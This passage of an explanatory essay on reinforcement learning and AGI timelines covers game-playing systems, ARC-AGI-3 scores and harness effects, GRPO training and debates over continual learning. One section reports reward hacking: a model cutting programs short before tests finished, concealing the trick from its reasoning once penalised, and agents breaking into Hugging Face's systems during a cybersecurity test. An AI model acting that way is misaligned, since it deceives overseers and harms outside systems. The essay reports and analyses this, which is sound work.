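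Models also need to learn hard-to-simulate tasks in fewer attempts. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a model reflects on feedback, tries again, and then trains on the improved behaviour so that it no longer needs to reflect. Models trained this way learned control and reasoning tasks more efficiently than models trained with standard methods. One result doesn't establish a trend, but a steady trend could be used to estimate when the number of attempts will be low enough. If learning a task now takes 100 million attempts and the number halves every year, it will fall to 10,000 in about 13 years, or in just over three years if it halves every three months.

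Performance must also keep improving as developers add compute and experience. Silver and Sutton describe the scalability of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as "potentially unlimited", but AlphaZero played games in a perfect simulator, where another million attempts required only more compute. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning yields much less improvement per FLOP than training on text, similar gains elsewhere could be very expensive.

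## What game-playing systems have shown

Researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have spent more than a decade building game-playing systems, and the results help show whether learned skills transfer. Games suit this research because the score can serve as the reward and losing does no harm.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. It received the picture on the screen and the score, but no rules. A neural network estimated Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, training moved that estimate toward

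r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

DQN's training target for each action was the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It also stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order is unstable.

DeepMind compared DQN, which had about 38 days of play per game, with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN got more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, and on some, such as *Breakout*, it scored many times higher. It scored about zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first reward in that game comes only after a long series of exact jumps and climbs, so an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets a reward to learn from.

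Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It was given an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It also learned a range of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and chose between them as it trained. Beating the benchmark on every game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play.

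### How self-play with tree search improves a policy

Go has too many possible positions for a program to search them all. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move, then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, sooner than many experts had expected.

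AlphaZero (2018) uses a simpler method that needs no human games.

1. A network takes a position and produces a probability P(a) for each move, and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play. At every step of a line it picks the move with the highest Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is the average value found after that move so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant.
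3. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.
4. The program plays one of the moves that the search tried most, and continues against itself until the game ends.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's share of tries, and its values match the final result.

Here is an invented position with three moves and c = 1.25. For simplicity, the value of each move stays fixed during the search.

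| Move | Network's probability | Value after search | Tries out of 800 | New training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −0.2 | 48 | 6% |
| B | 20% | +0.3 | 742 | 93% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 1% |

The network favoured move A, but the search found a strong reply to it and spent most of its effort on move B. After training, the network will favour B in similar positions without any search. The next search then starts from a better guess and can explore the important lines more deeply. The opponent is the same program, so it improves at the same rate and the games stay close enough to be informative.

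In 2017, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 and lost 6.

AlphaZero's search requires the exact rules of the game, because the program has to know what position follows each move. MuZero (2020) learns a model to use instead. One part of its network compresses what it observes into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward for an action, and a third predicts the best move and the value of the state. The internal state only has to contain what is needed for planning, so the network never has to reconstruct the board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and beat the human benchmark on 51 of 57 Atari games.

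| System | Needs human games? | Needs the rules to plan? | Games learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

Each step extended the method to more problems, but MuZero still has to train by playing the real game, which keeps score, enforces the rules and restarts on demand.

Systems for harder games again used human data. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map, by imitating almost a million recorded human games. Self-play alone can fail in StarCraft II. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar against a league that included its past versions and other agents built only to find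 weaknesses. It ended up ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a five-against-five battle game, by self-play without that imitation stage. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of over 7,000 games against the public. The matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Experience in human years

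| System | Experience | Time for one person playing without a break |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 38 days for each Atari game | 38 days |
| MuZero | 20 billion frames for each Atari game | 11 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million games | 16,000 years |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months of accelerated play | 45,000 years |

The board-game figures assume one hour per game. OpenAI gave the Dota figure itself.

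These totals come from projects that sought the highest possible score and had little reason to limit how much their agents played, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't work outside simulators. EfficientZero, a 2021 system based on MuZero, reached a median of 109% of human performance on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, about as much as the human player DQN was compared with had. The number of attempts an agent needs can therefore fall very quickly as methods improve.

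People also start with prior knowledge, which hours of play don't measure. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. A network with random starting parameters begins every game with even less knowledge than those players had. This suggests that much of the difference in how much play people and networks need comes from prior knowledge, which language models now get from text.

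### One method, many separate players

DQN learned 49 Atari games by training a separate network from scratch for each one. AlphaZero likewise trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. In both cases the same learning method worked across games, which supports the claim in "Reward is enough" that trial and error can produce very different skills. But each trained network could play only one game, and AlphaZero's chess network used nothing that its Go network had learned.

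Even within one game, a system's skill can be narrow. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and then moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. A person would hardly notice the change, but the agent's score collapsed. OpenAI later built 16 games that generate new levels automatically, and found that agents sometimes needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents trained on Atari games still lose much of their skill when someone makes the game easier.

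Go programs have a stranger weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The adversary gets KataGo to form a loop of stones around another group, and KataGo does not detect that the loop can be captured. The adversary won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman, although it is not good at Go in general. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

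KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but a copy of itself would hardly ever try this attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training KataGo against the attack, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. A system can therefore be far better than people on average and still fail in a way that no competent person would. Employers and regulators would care about such failures in a system doing more important work. The failures don't show that AGI is far away, because most definitions of AGI concern typical performance and don't require a system to withstand an opponent who has studied it.

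### One agent for many worlds

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It had 1.2 billion parameters and learned by imitating specialised agents and people. It got at least half of the expert's score on 450 of 604 tasks, but imitation limited it to roughly the level of the agents and people it copied. To test transfer to new tasks, DeepMind kept four tasks out of training and then gave Gato a few demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with some of them, but not with the Atari game Boxing, which looks very different from its training data.

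In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds in XLand, a simulated 3D playground that generates its own terrain and games, such as hide and seek or putting a purple cube next to a yellow ball. The agents then earned some reward on all the new generated test games except a handful that people couldn't do either. They adapted to some complex new games with 30 minutes of extra training, while agents starting from scratch couldn't learn those games at all. This is the kind of transfer that would shorten AGI timelines, although all the games use the same few objects and relations.

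AdA (2023) did not need the extra training. DeepMind gave this agent several tries at each XLand task and a memory that lasted from one try to the next, so it was rewarded for working out a task and then using what it had found. On tasks DeepMind's staff had designed by hand, it improved over a few minutes about as fast as people did, with its parameters frozen.

DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, learns a model of its environment and practises on the model's predictions. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, using a new network for each. It was the first system to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a dozen steps and offers few rewards along the way. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned the task from recordings, without playing the game during training, but found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts. This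 approach would be useful for work in which practice is slow or dangerous, if the success rate can be raised.

SIMA 2 (2025) instead starts from a language model, Google's Gemini. It plays commercial 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse, following instructions in ordinary language. The first SIMA completed 31% of its test tasks, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind says SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's rate. SIMA 2 also did better than its predecessor in two games that neither had trained on, ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks and remembers only its recent actions. SIMA 2 gets its general knowledge from text and images and learns to act on it by playing, which is closer to LeCun's account of where knowledge comes from than to how AlphaZero learned.

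### Unfamiliar games as a test

A language model that finishes a famous game may have been trained on a walkthrough. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to rule this out, made up of 135 new games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games have no instructions, words or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment, work out how things move and what counts as winning, and then plan. Each game's first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

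The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unknown environments, gives the score for each level as

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Here is an invented agent in a five-level game.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
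|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 120 | 6% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Unfinished | 0% |

The agent finished three of the five levels but scored only 11%. It would have scored 40% if it had finished them at the human pace. A low score can therefore mean slow progress or no progress, though the best models in March 2026 did make very little progress. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, while finishing only the tutorial of every game at a human pace would earn a few per cent.

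ARC Prize ranks models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which extended the trend and projected that the games would be saturated by the end of the year. The trend is steep partly because scores on individual games rise suddenly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its score on that game jumps from near zero to near the maximum.

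Some of the rise may also come from training on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have done this because it developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize deliberately made its private games unlike the public ones, which prevents memorisation but can't prevent a developer from training a model for this general kind of game.

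### Why another harness gave 99.9%

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. Between moves the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its hidden reasoning is lost. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI offers to all its customers, which preserve the reasoning from one request to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

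| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The adapter also made the runs cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

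OpenAI had already raised this issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish *Pokémon FireRed* yet do so badly on simple puzzles. With two memory features turned on, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times the official score of 7.8%, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so OpenAI's comparison may use different games from ARC Prize's.

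François Chollet, who created the benchmark, considers general settings of this kind fair if any customer can use them and the developer reports them. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. When Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness from researchers at Duke University, it scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another that the researchers hadn't seen. Some agents that write code to model each game now get near-perfect scores on the 25 public games, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that recent models may have seen those games in training, and that such results show only that the public set is saturated.

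By Chollet's rule, 99.9% is a legitimate score, and it is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since nobody would build a product that forgets its reasoning after every move. But it isn't comparable with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, although many news reports compared the two, including one by TNW, which later published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

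At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't make it easier to beat. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

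ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched the games, it said that saturating them would not prove a system had this ability. Astra's result removes one of the better arguments against near-term AGI, that language models can't learn a new environment without instructions. But the games cover a small range of skills, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, so other skills still need separate tests.

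### What games leave out

Players of ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the goal, but a programmer has written a fixed one, and the game confirms when they reach it. Someone who has to improve a school, however, must decide what counts as success, and colleagues may disagree about it even after the work is done. Self-play training requires a winner, which this kind of work may not have.

Mistakes in games also do little harm. Many ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo button, and a wasted move only slightly reduces efficiency. AlphaZero lost millions of chess games before it beat Stockfish. An agent that runs a power grid or treats patients can't learn by trying everything once. The KataGo result also shows that a system with a long record of success can still have a serious weakness.

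Games also give feedback almost at once. ARC Prize designed its games so that a person could finish each in about 20 minutes, and the screen changes after every action. Drug trials and business decisions take much longer to produce results, and many other things change in the meantime, so it is hard to tell which decision caused the result. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, for which it can't specify the winning condition in advance.

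## Reinforcement learning in language models

Unlike AlphaZero, which began its chess training with only the rules, a language model starts reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. By then it has learned some mathematics, several programming languages and many facts, so it can receive rewards from the start on fairly hard problems that an agent acting at random would almost never solve.

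At first, the rewards came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that this second model scores highly. This made chatbots more helpful, but raters can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. For many problems, a program can check the answer instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls rewards based on such checks "verifiable rewards", and its examples include correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores.

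### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known method in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, a pre-trained model that went straight into reinforcement learning without worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, with equal weight on the two.

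An example with four answers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?" The correct answer is 210.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pairs the numbers and gets 210 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B adds them one by one and gets 209 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C halves 20 × 20 and gets 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
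| D guesses 400 without any reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The last column compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of A more likely and every token of D less likely. B and C have no effect because their scores equal the average. GRPO also limits how much the model can gain from a large change in one step and penalises it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

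If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model answered each question 16 times, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. During training, the share of problems it solved on a single try on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach.

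R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the second round of imitation used about 800,000 samples, a mix of the model's own best answers and other kinds of text.

### What followed o1 and R1

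OpenAI had announced a similar advance four months earlier, in September 2024, without publishing the method. Its o1 model solved 74% of AIME problems on a single try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each question. DeepSeek then released R1's parameters and described its training method, so anyone with enough chips could build on the work.

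Developers soon extended the method from single answers to long series of actions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2025 that a supply chain of companies was building practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel (Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

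The timing fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found from 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics. This is the pattern one would expect if reinforcement learning had caused the acceleration, but it isn't proof, because models and budgets were growing too.

### Does training create ability or bring it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training by giving them many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its expected pass@k on that problem is

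1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, its chance is 60% on each of 70 problems and zero on the other 30.

| Tries per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 70% |
| 100 | 80% | 70% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning is far more useful than the original, but the original can solve a wider range of problems if someone checks enough of its answers. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 tries per problem scored about nine percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it. The original models were also already fairly likely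 to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and can narrow the range of approaches they try. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did add new reasoning.

The researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Correct answers can still come with bad reasoning, which is why *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues against rewarding the final answer alone.

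Researchers at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat the original even when both had many tries, and it solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. ProRL is good evidence that the narrowing isn't inevitable, but the model was very small and had already learned from R1 by distillation before this training began.

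The 2026 papers are still divided. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) lists research on both sides and argues that reinforcement learning builds new skills by making simpler ones reliable. This could greatly improve performance on tasks with many steps. For example, if a proof needs ten steps in a row and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 170,000 tries. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 35% of the time. The training may not have taught it any new step, yet a test with 1,000 tries would almost certainly have recorded the original model as unable to do the proof.

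*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In controlled experiments with artificial problems, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of its ability. This fits how GRPO works, since a model trained with it learns nothing from questions that are far too easy or far too hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that giving a model training problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take it beyond its starting ability.

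Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those supplied by pre-training matters less for timelines than the argument implies. If it could only bring out existing abilities, its gains would eventually run out, and further progress would depend on better pre-training. But the limit could be very high. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. If training makes an ability that appears once in a billion tries routine, that ability is new in practice.

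### How much improvement each increase in compute brings

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance rises during training. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

performance = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the early part of a run could predict the rest, up to 100,000 chip-hours. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 10,000 chip-hours for M and 1 for B, the curve gives these results.

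| Compute | Performance |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chip-hours | 40% |
| 100,000 chip-hours | 56% |
| 1 million chip-hours | 60% |

The second tenfold increase adds only about three points, so a company that kept using one recipe on one model would soon be wasting money. But Khatri and colleagues also found that some changes, including a larger model and longer answers, raise the ceiling on performance, while many others only help the model approach the same ceiling faster. To predict when progress will stop, a forecaster would need to know how often developers will find changes that raise the ceiling, which the levelling-off doesn't show.

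Toby Ord's estimate is more pessimistic. He started from OpenAI's charts of o1's AIME scores, where going from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much thinking per question, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Combining this with other estimates of the gains from longer thinking, he concluded that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

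If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and a millionfold increase takes almost nine. Better algorithms would shorten both times. At the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute assumed earlier, the millionfold increase takes about five years if reinforcement learning benefits from new algorithms as much as pre-training does. Ord's figures would mean later AGI dates for anyone who expects reinforcement learning to supply most of the remaining progress.

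Ord's estimate is based mainly on one early model and one exam, and the slowdown it suggests has not yet appeared in Epoch AI's index or METR's time horizons. The estimate could still be right if companies used much more compute to achieve those gains, or if new training methods replaced the one he measured. But the results are evidence against using his ratio to forecast when progress will slow, because training methods have kept changing.

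### From checkable work to other work

R1-Zero was early evidence that skill in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other tasks. DeepSeek found that it did poorly at writing and answering general questions, which its rewards had not covered. Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. In a controlled comparison, though, more of the improvement transferred to other subjects when models were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning than when they were trained by imitation.

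Supporters of the method point to its record since then. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that models which first excelled at the AIME in late 2024 became capable general assistants over the next two years. He thinks they now lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence (Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*). Progress did follow that order, but companies also spent those two years building training environments for the new tasks, so the record doesn't show whether skills spread to new tasks or developers trained them one at a time. Know-how and experimentation also make up a large part of most jobs, so these gaps matter more than Wang suggests.

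When a program can't grade the work, as with an essay, developers train another model to judge it or give a model a checklist to mark against. Models find ways to get high scores from trained judges without doing better work, a problem that checkable rewards had avoided. DeepSeek trained a judge of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, but it did not use trained judges for reasoning because of this problem. Even for general tasks, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, after seeing that more steps could cause the same problem.

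Researchers call this reward hacking, and programs that check answers are vulnerable to it too. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned, during training on programming tasks, to end a program before all the tests had run. When they penalised it for mentioning such tricks in its written reasoning, it often kept using them without mentioning them. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

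Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He still expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This cheating, known as reward hacking, is therefore a weak reason to expect progress to stop soon. It gives more reason to distrust scores from tasks that resemble a model's training, because the model may have learned to satisfy the checker instead of doing the work.

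The best evidence that the gains remain uneven is that models failed in METR's November tests on tasks that need judgment, such as designing AI evaluations. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reviews more unusual experiments, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. If each kind of messy work needs its own training environment and reliable grader, AI that can write software could arrive many years before AGI.

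### Learning on the job and from few examples

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it, so it doesn't pick up a company's clients, software and recent mistakes over a month of work, as an employee would. It starts each task with only the information someone gives it about them. Learning that continues through use is called continual learning, and many sceptics consider it the main ability that models lack.

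In June 2025, Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compared using today's models to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. He argued that no set of notes would produce a good player. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. By December he was challenging people who expect AGI soon, arguing that there is little point in paying companies to drill AI in Excel if it will shortly learn on the job, and that if it does need the drilling, it isn't close to learning like a person.

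The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He also criticised the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. In the example above, answer A might have included a wrong turn before reaching 210, and training would have made that wrong turn more likely too. A person would look back and work out which part had helped. Richard Sutton objects to using language models as the foundation. He thinks that they learn to imitate people rather than to pursue goals in the world, and that an agent able to learn continually will need a different design.

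Critics also object to how much practice models need. R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers, while a student preparing for a contest might work through a few thousand problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the same podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that synthetic data works well for tasks a program can check, but that learning from far fewer examples will probably require new methods.

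Parts of this argument have good replies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, treats continual learning as largely an engineering problem, which better memory and access to the right documents could solve without changing the model's parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, he has finished teaching it. A company can also copy a trained model thousands of times, so even a skill that takes a huge amount of practice may cost little to train per copy.

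GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the replies for small environments, because the model learned unfamiliar games within a single session without changing its parameters. They provide little evidence about jobs in which useful lessons accumulate over a year.

### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

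He has not concluded that the missing abilities have arrived. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still describes current models as worse than people at almost everything, and observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. What changed is who he expects to supply the missing abilities. His argument runs as follows:

1. Models have gone from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to major open problems in 2026, because mathematics offers clear problems and checkable answers.
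2. AI research offers them too. A developer can measure whether a change makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen, or quicker to master an unfamiliar video game.
3. AI research needs less theory than mathematics does. Much of it consists of persistence and combining known ideas, and one researcher has told Patel that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier.
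4. Improvements in learning methods are general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else.
5. Automated researchers could therefore compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and the systems at the end of it would have the abilities that current ones lack.

The first step is well supported, even though mathematicians are still checking some of the results. Patel quotes Ord's reservation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies mostly want things that work rather than new theory.

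The second step is weaker. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel's measures are hard to fake individually, but reward hacking is common even on simple programming tests, and a month of learning on the job would take a month to measure unless someone found a faster substitute. He answers her point about data better. A study he helped to fund found that better data explains more of the improvement in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs do, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

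In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. If continual learning needs a new idea rather than more experiments, his view implies a later date for AGI than Patel's.

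Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training environments, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, but his median for full automation is 2040 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

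## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Patel and Lambert disagree about whether AI will do much to speed up AI research, and outsiders have begun to measure the effect. Forecasters who extend a past trend assume that the old pace will continue, so if AI is speeding up its own development, the dates they predict for AGI will be too late.

Suppose AGI requires as much further progress as ten years would bring at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

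| What happens to the pace of progress | Wait for AGI |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 years |
| It doubles now and stays there | 5 years |
| It doubles now and keeps rising, doubling every two years | 2.9 years |
| It doubles now and keeps rising, doubling every year | 2.2 years |

A trend fitted only to recent data already includes some of the speed-up from AI. A forecaster who extends that trend and then halves the remaining time to account for the speed-up counts that part twice.

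### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

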